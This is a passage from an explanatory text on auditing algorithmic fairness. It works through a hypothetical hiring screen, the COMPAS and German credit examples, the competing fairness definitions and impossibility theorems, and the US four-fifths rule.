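Controlling for other factors can change a result or leave it almost unchanged. In *Fairness Definitions Explained*, Verma and Rubin (2018) trained an ordinary statistical model on the records of 1,000 German loan applicants and checked it against twenty definitions of fairness. They compared men and women who were or had been married. The model predicted good credit for 81% of the men and 75% of the women, which they counted as a failure of demographic parity. After they controlled for loan amount, credit history, employment and age, the figures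 were 46% for men and 49% for women, which they counted as a pass. For COMPAS, by contrast, Yuan and Wang found a gap of 26 percentage points among all defendants and 25 among those with earlier offences.

A comparison on one factor may still miss unequal treatment. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes a system that looks fair on average but consistently ranks members of a protected group below other people with identical task-relevant features. The paper proposes an audit that removes the influence of all the recorded features from both the ranking and the protected attribute, then tests whether any association between the two remains.

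### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

Equal opportunity requires suitable applicants to have the same chance in both groups, meaning equal true positive rates:

P(selected | suitable, A) = P(selected | suitable, B)

Equalized odds adds a second condition, equal false positive rates:

P(selected | unsuitable, A) = P(selected | unsuitable, B)

The hiring screen satisfies both definitions. In each group it selects 80% of suitable applicants and 20% of unsuitable ones.

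The German credit model shows that a system can meet equal opportunity without meeting equalized odds. Verma and Rubin found that it approved 86% of the men and 86% of the women whose records showed good credit, so equal opportunity held. But it approved 70% of the men with bad credit and only 55% of the women with bad credit, so equalized odds failed.

These definitions require the auditor to know the true outcome for both accepted and rejected people. *P2NIA* (2025), which proposes an auditing method, calls access to true outcomes "a strong assumption". In hiring, the assumption is usually false because employers seldom learn how rejected applicants would have performed. An employer could find out by hiring a random sample of them, but few would agree to do so.

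The recorded outcome may also be wrong. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, give the example of a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Police make more arrests where they patrol more, so a resident without an arrest record may have committed a crime unnoticed. A system could predict arrests with equal error rates across groups and still reproduce the effects of unequal policing. In a hiring audit, the label "suitable" may be wrong in a similar way if it means only that a supervisor rated the person highly.

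### Equal accuracy

Equal accuracy requires the screen to be right equally often in each group:

P(decision is correct | A) = P(decision is correct | B)

The screen makes 400 correct selections and 400 correct rejections in group A, and 160 correct selections and 640 correct rejections in group B. In each group, 800 of 1,000 decisions are correct, or 80%, so equal accuracy holds. To check this, the auditor needs the same data as for equalized odds.

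Equal accuracy is a weak test of fairness because it counts both kinds of error alike. Group A's 200 errors are 100 wrongful rejections and 100 wrongful selections, while group B's are 40 wrongful rejections and 160 wrongful selections. Equal accuracy would hold even if the employer rejected every application from group B unread. It would be right about the 800 unsuitable applicants and wrong about the 200 suitable ones, so its accuracy for group B would still be 80%.

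COMPAS also does well on this measure. Yuan and Wang found that its overall accuracy differed by only 2 percentage points between Black and other defendants, while its true positive rate differed by 23 points and its false positive rate by 22.

### Predictive parity

Predictive parity starts from the decision and asks how often it was right. Selected applicants should turn out to be suitable equally often in each group, which means equal precision:

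P(suitable | selected, A) = P(suitable | selected, B)

The screen's precision is 80% in group A and 50% in group B, so it fails predictive parity, which requires equal precision across groups. A recruiter who noticed this would have reason to trust the screen's choices from group B less, even though suitable applicants from both groups had the same chance of getting through.

Predictive parity is easier to test in hiring than equalized odds because it requires outcomes only for the people selected. The employer will eventually have those outcomes if it hires everyone the screen selects. An auditor who relied on personnel files alone would therefore find that precision differed between the groups but could not tell that the true positive rates were equal.

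COMPAS and the German credit model both do well on this measure. Precision differed between groups by 6 percentage points for COMPAS, which is within Yuan and Wang's tolerance, and by 1 point for the credit model. The developer of COMPAS relied on this kind of standard to defend it.

### Calibration

Many systems produce a score, and someone decides later where to draw the line. Calibration applies to the score. People with the same score should have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group:

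P(suitable | score, A) = P(suitable | score, B)

A stricter version also requires the score to equal that chance, so that 70% of the people with a score of 70% are suitable. The hiring tables contain only decisions, not scores, so suppose a different tool gives every applicant a score of 70% or 30%, and 200 people apply from each group.

| | Score 70% | Suitable among them | Score 30% | Suitable among them |
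|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 150 | 105 (70%) | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| Group B | 50 | 35 (70%) | 150 | 45 (30%) |

The tool is perfectly calibrated. But if an employer interviewed everyone with the higher score, 75% of group A and 25% of group B would get interviews. These would include 105 of the 120 suitable people in group A but only 35 of the 80 in group B.

To test calibration, the auditor needs scores and true outcomes across the whole range, including for applicants who scored too low to be selected. Verma and Rubin found the German credit model well calibrated only for scores of 0.6 and above. It was far off at a score of about 0.1, where all of the men but only 30% of the women had good credit. Few applicants may have scored that low, which would make these figures unreliable, but an average over all scores would have hidden the problem.

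### The results so far, and what they count

| Definition | Data needed besides group membership | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Decisions | 50% | 32% | Fails |
| Equal opportunity | Decisions about suitable applicants, including rejected ones | 80% | 80% | Holds |
| Equalized odds | Decisions and true suitability for all applicants | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | Holds |
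| Equal accuracy | Decisions and true suitability for all applicants | 80% | 80% | Holds |
| Predictive parity | True suitability of selected applicants | 80% | 50% | Fails |

All five tests count decisions without measuring their effects on people. Wilms and Heitz (2026) observe in *Fairness vs Performance* that the usual measures treat a favourable decision as equally valuable to everyone who gets it. Their counterexample is a medical treatment with severe side effects, which helps a patient who has the disease and harms one who does not. Similarly, an unsuitable applicant who gives up another job to take this one and is dismissed after two months may be worse off than one who was rejected.

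Wilms and Heitz adopt a remedy from earlier work by Baumann and colleagues. They assign a value to each combination of decision and outcome, then compare the average value between groups. Suppose a suitable person gains 1 from being selected, an unsuitable person loses 0.5, and rejection counts as 0. Group A's average is then (400 − 50) / 1,000 = 0.35, and group B's is (160 − 80) / 1,000 = 0.08. Group B's average benefit is less than a quarter of group A's, although its selection rate is 64% of group A's. The values assigned to each outcome are invented for this example, and an auditor would have to justify the ones they used.

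### Individual fairness

A process can produce equal rates for men and women while applying different criteria to each. Individual fairness is meant to prevent this by requiring that similar people receive similar decisions.

Dwork and colleagues turned this into a formula. Let M(x) be the probabilities of the possible decisions about person x, D the distance between two sets of such probabilities, and d(x, y) a number for how different persons x and y are with respect to the task. Then for every pair of people:

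D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

In other words, the treatment of two people may differ no more than the people themselves do. When the only decisions are "select" and "reject", D can be the difference between two people's chances of selection. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

A fixed cut-off breaks this rule. An applicant just above the line has a 100% chance and one just below it has none, even if the two are almost identical. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the system decide partly by lottery, with chances that change gradually from one applicant to the next. Giving everyone the same chance always satisfies the rule but is useless to an employer, so the researchers look for the system that serves the employer best while obeying the rule.

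Finding d is difficult, and Dwork and colleagues say that justifying the availability of such a distance is one of the most challenging aspects of their approach. They expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) finds the idea of an outside authority sound but still questions what "similar" means, and mentions Ilvento's proposal to use a human arbiter. Verma and Rubin are warier of experts because their implicit biases can end up in the distance.

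Suppose two applicants have the same qualifications and test results, but one spent three years out of work looking after a child. The screen must treat them alike unless the distance d counts the gap in employment, in which case it may treat them very differently. People who disagree about what is fair here will therefore disagree about how to define d. Dwork and colleagues recognise this when they discuss affirmative action. One justification for it is that the usual distance overlooks potential that unequal access to resources has left undeveloped. They suggest adjusting the distance in such cases, and compare this to colleges adding points to the test scores of disadvantaged students.

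Verma and Rubin's experiments show how much the result depends on the choice of distance measure. They first set the distance between two applicants to 0 if the two differed only in gender and to 1 otherwise. They created a copy of each applicant with the opposite gender, and the credit model changed its decision for 8.8% of them. They then based the distance on age, dividing the age difference by the largest one in the data, 56 years. The model broke the rule for no applicants when the copies were five years apart in age, but for 6.7% when they were 25 years apart.

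Even with an agreed distance between people, an auditor cannot check everyone. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that in many realistic settings the distance will not be a simple function of the recorded features, and that no method based on sampling can guarantee the rule for every pair of people. An auditor cannot check the rule at all from the hiring tables, because they contain only totals.

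Individual fairness also doesn't ensure that groups get similar results. Dwork and colleagues prove that it guarantees nearly equal selection rates only if the two groups as a whole are close together under the chosen distance. If that distance mostly reflects suitability, and half of one group but only a fifth of the other is suitable, the rule permits a large gap in selection rates.

### Counterfactual fairness

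The simplest way to stop a system from using race or sex is to delete that column from its data, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness". It doesn't work if other columns carry the same information. Verma and Rubin retrained the credit model without gender, repeated the gender swap, and found that no decisions changed. They took this to indicate that no other feature was standing in for gender. But changing gender can't affect a model that doesn't use it as an input, so the result would have been the same however many stand-ins the data contained.

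Kusner and colleagues approach the problem through causes. They call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. For an applicant in group A with a given record, this means:

P(selected, had the group been A | record, A) = P(selected, had the group been B | record, A)

To calculate the right-hand side, the auditor needs a causal model, which is a diagram of what affects what, with an equation for each arrow. The auditor first estimates the person's unobserved background traits from the record, then changes the person's group in the model and recalculates everything the group affects, ending with the decision.

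Their first example is an insurer that charges more for red cars. In the imagined world, the diagram is:

race → red car ← aggressive driving → accidents

Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars therefore charges them more for a preference that, in their case, has nothing to do with accidents. Deleting race from the data does not fix this, because the price still depends on the colour of the car. In a simple linear version, *adding* race to the model does, because the model can then subtract the part of the colour preference that comes from race and keep the part that comes from aggressive driving.

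A correspondence test varies only the signal of group membership, while counterfactual fairness also changes whatever the group would have affected. If being a woman leads to longer career breaks in the causal model, a female applicant's male counterpart would have a shorter one. Some variants relax the requirement by accepting certain routes from the group to the decision, much as conditional demographic parity accepts certain factors.

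Kusner and colleagues tried the definition on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting their first-year grades. They assumed that race, sex and an unobserved quality they called "knowledge" all affected students' admission test scores, earlier grades and first-year grades. A prediction based only on estimated knowledge, which met the definition, had a typical error of 0.929. That was about 6% larger than the 0.873 for a model that used race, sex, test scores and earlier grades.

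Kusner and colleagues also tested the ordinary models by simulating the same students with a different race or sex. The predictions changed with race but hardly at all with sex. They explain the second result by the very weak link between sex and the scores in their causal model. Whether the predictions counted as fair therefore depended on the causal model they had assumed.

### Disputes over causal models

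Kusner and colleagues concede that data cannot determine which causal model is right, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, even experimental ones. They describe the untestable parts of a model as conjectures. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that someone must first choose which hypothetical worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to the real world. In the hiring case, an employer could draw a diagram in which sex has no effect on career breaks, while a rejected applicant could draw one that includes the effect. In related work, Kusner and colleagues developed a partial answer, which is to require a system to be approximately fair under several competing models.

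Researchers also disagree about whether race or sex can be a cause at all. A doctor can give a patient a drug or withhold it, but nobody can change an applicant's race and leave everything else about them the same. An applicant of a different race might have had different parents, neighbourhood and schools, and it is unclear in what sense they would be the same applicant. Kusner and colleagues reply that "changing race" is shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible alone even if nobody could make them all together. They cite experiments that randomise the names on job applications. These experiments show that an employer's perception of race can cause a rejection, but they are weaker support for the larger claim, because a name is only one part of what the model would have to change.

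The definition may also add less than its complexity suggests. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that every counterfactually fair system has equal selection rates, and that a trivial change makes any system with equal selection rates counterfactually fair. In tests on several data sets, two simple methods beat three algorithms designed for counterfactual fairness on fairness, accuracy and speed. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence.

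The first half of Rosenblatt's argument is sound if group membership is unrelated to the background traits in the causal model, as in the law school example. Both groups then have the same mix of traits, so decisions that don't depend on group must select the same share of each. The hiring screen selects 50% of one group and 32% of the other, so under this assumption it can't be counterfactually fair. Without the assumption, we can't tell from the tables whether it is counterfactually fair.

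### The verdict on the hiring screen

The screen passes three of the five definitions that the tables can test and fails two. This count isn't meaningful by itself, because it depends on which definitions are included. Equal opportunity is one of the two conditions in equalized odds, so any system that passes equalized odds also passes equal opportunity. Verma and Rubin's list also includes "treatment equality", which compares the ratio of wrongful rejections to wrongful selections across groups. That ratio is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, so adding this definition would change the count to three passes and three failures. Verma and Rubin's own credit model satisfied six of their twenty definitions, partly satisfied two and failed eight, and they did not test the four causal ones.

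The vendor could say that suitable applicants have the same chance of selection in both groups, and a rejected applicant could say that the screen selects far fewer people from group B. Both statements are true of the same 2,000 decisions, so the word "fair" has no definite meaning in an audit report that doesn't name a definition.

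## Which definitions can hold at the same time

The hiring screen satisfies equalized odds but fails predictive parity. As long as 50% of group A and 20% of group B are suitable, a useful screen can satisfy both only if it never selects an unsuitable applicant. Researchers proved this around 2016, during a public argument about COMPAS, the criminal risk score. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) trace the problem back to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that they could not all hold together.

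### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters used a public records request to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the people scored before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

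| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| **False positive rate** | 45% | 23% |
| **False negative rate** | 28% | 48% |
| **Precision** | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the two error rates, while the developer, Northpointe (now equivant), relied on similar precision across groups. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. ProPublica replied that the company was evaluating the tool from the viewpoint of its customers, mainly judges, and that things look different to a defendant wrongly labeled a future criminal.

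Both sets of figures are correct because they express the same group of people as a share of different totals. The 805 Black defendants who had a higher score and did not reoffend are 45% of the 1,795 who did not reoffend, and 37% of the 2,174 who had a higher score. The corresponding shares for white defendants are 23% and 41%, so the tool's mistakes look much worse for Black defendants by the first measure and slightly better by the second.

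Critics raised two objections to ProPublica's analysis, but neither removes the conflict. Some thought the cut-off was too low, but when ProPublica counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives. The other objection, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), is that an error in building the dataset raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the dataset lowers precision but hardly changes the error rates. If the odds of reoffending fall by the same proportion in both groups, precision remains similar, at about 54% for Black defendants and 50% for white defendants.

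### Why the rates cannot all match

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' figures are linked arithmetically. In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people are suitable (or, for COMPAS, reoffend) and the other (1 − p)N are not. TPR and FPR stand for the true and false positive rates.

1. The system selects a share TPR of the suitable people, so the number of true positives is TPR × pN.
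2. Rearranging the definition of precision gives false positives = true positives × (1 − precision) / precision.
3. The false positive rate is false positives divided by (1 − p)N. Substituting the first two lines, N cancels:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR

This identity follows only from the definitions of the rates, so it holds for any yes-or-no decision, whether a person or a program makes it. If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, only the first factor, which depends on the base rate, can differ between them. So if their base rates differ, their false positive rates must differ too.

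Suppose the vendor wants precision and the true positive rate to be 80% in both groups:

- Group A: (0.5 / 0.5) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.8 = 0.20
- Group B: (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.8 = 0.05

The false positive rate must be 20% in group A and 5% in group B. The screen would still select 160 suitable people from group B, but the number of unsuitable people it selects from that group would fall from 160 to 40. An unsuitable applicant would be four times as likely to be selected in group A as in group B, so equalized odds would not hold.

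The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, or if precision is 100%, which makes the middle factor zero. Yes-or-no decisions can meet the second condition without being perfect, although writers often call it "perfect prediction". A screen that selected 300 suitable people from group A, 120 from group B and nobody else would have a true positive rate of 60%, a false positive rate of zero and precision of 100% in both groups, even though it missed 280 suitable people. Few real screens avoid mistaken selections entirely.

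Auditors can also use the identity to quickly check a vendor's claims. If a vendor reports 80% precision, an 80% true positive rate and a 20% false positive rate for both groups, with base rates of 50% and 20%, at least one of these figures is wrong.

In ProPublica's COMPAS data, the base rates are 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the odds of reoffending are 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. With equal precision and equal true positive rates, their false positive rate would have been 1.63 times that of white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91, so the difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap. The rest arose mostly because COMPAS gave a higher score to 72% of the Black defendants who reoffended but only 52% of the white ones.

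Equal precision doesn't determine which error rate must differ between groups. A tool with 61% precision for both groups could have had a false positive rate of 30% for both, but it would then have flagged 44% of Black reoffenders and 72% of white ones.

Chouldechova also worked out how the gap could affect sentences. Suppose every defendant with a higher score gets a sentence that is longer than everyone else's by a fixed amount. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between racial groups is then that extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the label adds 12 months, the 21-point gap means Black defendants who would not have reoffended serve about two and a half months longer on average. This doesn't apply where officials use a high score to offer help, since the label may then be a benefit.

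### The same conflict for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion theorem about scores. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** the stricter version, in which each score equals the chance of the outcome.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
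- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

The reason takes only a few lines of algebra. Let s₁ be the average score of suitable people and s₀ the average score of unsuitable people. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so p = p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀. Rearranged, this is:

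s₀ = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − s₁)

The two balance conditions require the same s₁ and s₀ in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when s₁ is 100% and s₀ is zero, which is perfect prediction.

The calibrated tool in the previous section gave everyone a score of 70% or 30%, and the base rates were 60% in group A and 40% in group B. Suitable applicants score 65% on average in group A and 47.5% in group B, while unsuitable applicants average 52.5% and 35%. A suitable applicant from group B therefore scores lower, on average, than an unsuitable applicant from group A, even though the scores are calibrated.

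Like Chouldechova's identity, the theorem holds whatever method produces the scores. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that human decision-makers are open to the same criticism as algorithms.

### Which pairs conflict

Matsui Smola and Smola sort definitions for scores into three families: the same distribution of scores in each group (the counterpart of demographic parity), the same distribution in each group among people with the same outcome (equalized odds), and scores that mean the same thing in each group (calibration, or a slightly looser version of it). When base rates differ between groups, any two of these conflict. A score that meets the first and second contains no information about the outcome, only a perfect score can meet the second and third, and no score can meet the first and third.

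Fairness definitions are easier to satisfy together for yes-or-no decisions, because equal opportunity and predictive parity each restrict only one rate. The table uses the hiring example's base rates of 50% and 20%, with 1,000 applicants in each group.

| Pair of definitions | Can a useful screen meet both? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, equalized odds | No | Suitable and unsuitable people would need the same chance of selection |
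| Demographic parity, equal opportunity | Yes | Select 500 from each group, including 80% of the suitable people; false positive rates are 20% and 42.5% |
| Demographic parity, predictive parity | Yes | Select 200 from each group, 150 of them suitable; true positive rates are 30% and 75% |
| Equal opportunity, predictive parity | Yes | Both rates are 80%; false positive rates are 20% and 5% |
| Equalized odds, predictive parity | Only with no false positives | Precision is 100% |
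| Equalized odds, equal accuracy | Only if false positive and false negative rates are equal | The present screen does this, with 20% for both |

Satisfying both definitions in a pair marked "yes" always disadvantages someone whom neither definition protects. In the third row, a suitable person from group A has less than half the chance that a suitable person from group B has. An auditor who tests only a compatible pair could report two passes without noticing this disadvantage.

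### Approximate versions

The theorems described so far concern exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that their conditions can nearly hold together only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. But an auditor can't work out from this result how far base rates could differ, or how imperfect prediction could be, under a five-point tolerance.

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) listed the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and precision that two groups could have under Chouldechova's identity, in steps of one percentage point. When they required all three measures to be equal across groups, they found 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates. When they allowed differences of up to ten points, they found 199,314. With a five-point tolerance, they still found plenty of combinations as long as the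 base rates were less than 20 points apart, and they regard gaps of 10 to 15 points as common in practice.

They then searched each of five real datasets for a set of people whose selection would meet all three conditions, within a tolerance, without lowering precision. In the New York employment data, where 44% of women and 49% of men had the outcome, they found such a set no matter how many people were selected. They found none in the data on a Ukrainian school examination in German, where the rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban students.

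They also found none in the Ukrainian-language examination, although the rates there were only 6 points apart (4% for girls and 11% for boys). This is because Chouldechova's identity depends on the odds, p / (1 − p), which are 2.7 times as large for the boys as for the girls. In the employment data, the ratio is only 1.2. An auditor should therefore compare the odds in each group instead of subtracting one base rate from the other.

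These experiments show less than the paper's title suggests. Bell and colleagues chose people whose outcomes were already known, and they argue that a model selecting those people must exist because it could look each of them up. This proves that a solution is arithmetically possible, but not that anyone could train a model to find those people in advance.

Fixed tolerances also become too loose when a system selects few people. Bell and colleagues found that shorter selection lists made the conditions easier to meet, which they attribute to higher precision. But shorter lists also push true and false positive rates towards zero, where any gap in percentage points is small. Suppose the employer has 60 interview slots and gives 50 to group A (40 of them to suitable people) and 10 to group B (8 to suitable people). Precision is 80% in both groups, true positive rates are 8% and 4%, and false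 positive rates are 2% and 0.25%. All the gaps are within five percentage points, but a suitable applicant from group A is twice as likely to get an interview as one from group B, which an auditor would see by comparing ratios instead.

When the employer selects more people, the hiring screen can pass with a five-point tolerance only if the screen also improves. For example, it could pass with true positive rates of 80% and 85%, false positive rates of 8% and 3%, and precision of 91% and 88%. To reach those rates, the vendor would have to cut group A's false positive rate from 20% to 8% without rejecting more suitable people.

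The choice of tolerance can also determine whether a system passes a fairness test. Yuan and Wang knew of no formal guide for setting the tolerance and borrowed their 20-point figure from the four-fifths rule. At 25 points, COMPAS would have passed equalized odds as well as predictive parity, and the report would not have shown the conflict between these two definitions, which is the best known in the field.

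### Accuracy as part of the trade-off

A vendor may say that a fairer system would be less accurate. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show that this is only partly right. They study scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group, and prove that:

weighted gaps in average scores + weighted miscalibration = mean squared error × (share of suitable people who are in group A − share of unsuitable people who are in group A)

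The gaps on the left are differences between groups among people with the same outcome. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". For the tool with scores of 70% and 30%, the mean squared error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Group A contains 60% of the suitable people and 40% of the unsuitable ones, so the budget is 0.21 × 0.2 = 0.042. Because the tool is calibrated within each group, the whole budget consists of gaps in average scores. The gap is 17.5 points among suitable people and the same among unsuitable ones.

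If better information lets the vendor use scores of 90% and 10%, still calibrated and with the same base rates, the mean squared error falls to 0.09, the budget to 0.018, and both gaps to 7.5 points. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only exchange one kind of unfairness for another, and one that lowers accuracy increases the total. Experiments on standard datasets were consistent with this.

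The total can also mislead because a gap that favours group A can cancel one that favours group B. Elzayn and Goldin caution that this does not make such offsets ethically acceptable. Accuracy here is measured against the recorded outcome, so the budget can shrink even if that record is biased, as arrest records can be.

Wilms and Heitz derive the Pareto frontier for a decision-maker using the information it already has. This is the set of decision rules that can't be improved on either fairness or the decision-maker's goals without doing worse on the other. For a wide range of fairness measures, these rules apply cut-offs to each person's probability of success, and the cut-offs can differ between groups. In one of their examples, a training method produced group-specific cut-offs without access to the protected attribute. Some measures also lead to rules that few employers would want to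 defend, because they prefer people with a lower chance of success to people with a higher one.

The frontier depends on the people being assessed, on what they and the decision-maker stand to gain or lose, and on the fairness measure, but not on the software. An auditor with a good estimate of how the probabilities of success are distributed in each group could work out roughly where it lies. If the vendor's screen falls well short of it, a fairer screen was possible without making the employer worse off, and the impossibility theorems don't justify the shortfall.

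The theorems also assume that base rates are fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops this assumption and lets people respond to the decision rule, for example by training for a job because they expect a fair chance of getting it. It proves that equal error rates and predictive parity can then hold at the same time, even if the groups differ substantially in their costs and in the information available about them. Chouldechova's identity still applies, so the change in behaviour has to make the base rates equal unless there are no false positives. The proof shows only that this can happen, so an auditor would need evidence that people respond in this way before relying on it.

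### Whether a system that fails a test can be fair

The theorems imply that, apart from the exceptions, no system can pass every test. To conclude that no system can be fair, one must also assume that each of the conflicting definitions is a *necessary* condition of fairness. Kleinberg and colleagues write only that any scores can be "subject to natural criticisms on the grounds of bias". Others have gone further, including the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, who concluded that "Race neutrality is not attainable".

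Several philosophers deny that all the conflicting definitions measure fairness. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, and objects to the term "tradeoff" for their conflict with calibration because it implies that both measures capture something important. Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) makes a broader argument with an invented case. Each person receives a random coin, labelled with its true probability of landing heads, and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the probability is above 50%. Hedden considers the algorithm perfectly fair because it ignores the rooms and no other method can be expected to predict better.

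| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |

Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds, predictive parity and equal accuracy all fail, even though the base rates are equal. They fail because Room B has more coins whose chance of heads is close to 50%, and those flips are harder to predict. Of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden examines, only calibration within groups holds. Hedden concludes that the other ten are not necessary for fairness.

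The example establishes that conclusion, because one fair system that fails a test is enough to show that fairness doesn't require passing it. It is less clear how well the example applies to an auditor's work on a hiring screen. Hedden admits that rooms are unlike races. Nobody has been oppressed for being in room B, and the room doesn't affect the coin. Hedden is also mainly concerned with predictions and accepts that people can use a fair prediction unfairly, but an auditor usually has to assess the decisions too.

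A reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute objects that each coin is labelled with its own true probability, whereas most automated systems infer a person's prospects from data about other people. The reply accepts that the criteria are not necessary for every system but argues that they may still be necessary for some of the most widely used ones. This seems the strongest objection, because the coin case leaves out the errors that such inference can produce. For example, a hiring screen that learned mainly from past employees in group A may judge group B's applicants badly, which could show up as unequal error rates.

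Calibration is also a weak safeguard by itself. A screen could ignore every application, score everyone in group A at 50% and everyone in group B at 20%, and be perfectly calibrated within each group. An employer that interviewed everyone above 40% would then reject all of group B. The researcher Sharad Goel, whose talk is announced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, likewise argues that calibration does little to guarantee equitable decisions and that equal error rates can harm the groups they are meant to protect.

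Hedden agrees that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, and suggests that fairness may also require the algorithm not to use group membership or stand-ins for it. But these two requirements can also conflict. If the coins had no labels, and we knew only that coins in room A land heads 10% of the time and coins in room B 30%, the only calibrated scores would be based on the room.

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite checklist can certify fairness, because two groups can match on every listed comparison and still differ on another. This holds even when base rates are equal. However, they count any difference between the groups' data as a potential violation, including differences that nobody would call unfair, such as how far applicants live from the office. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a fairness certificate based on a list of passed tests, but it doesn't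 show that every system treats someone unfairly.

All these results concern comparisons between groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that the literature also covers non-comparative complaints, which don't depend on how anyone else fares. A defendant detained because of someone else's criminal record has such a complaint, even if courts make this mistake equally often in every group. No impossibility theorem prevents a court from correcting the record, or an employer from explaining a rejection and hearing an appeal.

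Hedden accepts that a failed test can be evidence of unfairness. The strength of that evidence depends partly on whether an innocent explanation fits. For the hiring screen, the auditor could check whether applicants from one group cluster near the cut-off, as the coins in room B do. If they don't, the auditor should check whether the screen has poorer information about that group, or whether the record of who was "suitable" is biased.

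## What laws and standards require an auditor to measure

Few laws specify which of the conflicting definitions of fairness an auditor must test. New York City's law on hiring software does, by prescribing an exact formula. The European Union, Colorado, California and Illinois have written rules on discrimination by AI systems without naming a fairness metric, so the auditor or the client has to choose one. None of these rules specifies how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

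### The four-fifths rule

New York's formula comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. As Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues explain in *Auditing the Audits*, federal agencies following the Guidelines generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as a sign of adverse impact. The hiring screen's impact ratio of 0.64 is below that threshold. To reach 0.8, the screen would have to select 400 people from group B instead of 320.

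The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces many workplace civil rights laws, calls this "merely a rule of thumb". One reason for caution is that the ratio doesn't reflect how many people applied. Suppose ten people apply from each of two groups, and an employer selects five from the first and three from the second. The ratio is 0.6, but selecting one more person from the second group would raise it to 0.8. Now suppose 20,000 people apply from each group, and the employer selects 50% of the first and 45% of the second. The ratio is 0.9, but the gap is far too large to be chance, and the second group gets 1,000 fewer places. Under the Guidelines, agencies should be careful with small numbers, and a smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant.

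Adverse impact is also only the first step in a legal case. The employer can respond that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have served its purpose with less impact. The delivery company in the earlier example had a ratio of 0.5, having selected 40% of group A and 20% of group B, but it could defend the difference because drivers need a licence. An employer with a ratio of 0.9 could lose if its test has nothing to do with the job.

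### Disparate impact and disparate treatment

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the intent. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts that the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971 and that Congress wrote it into Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, in 1991.

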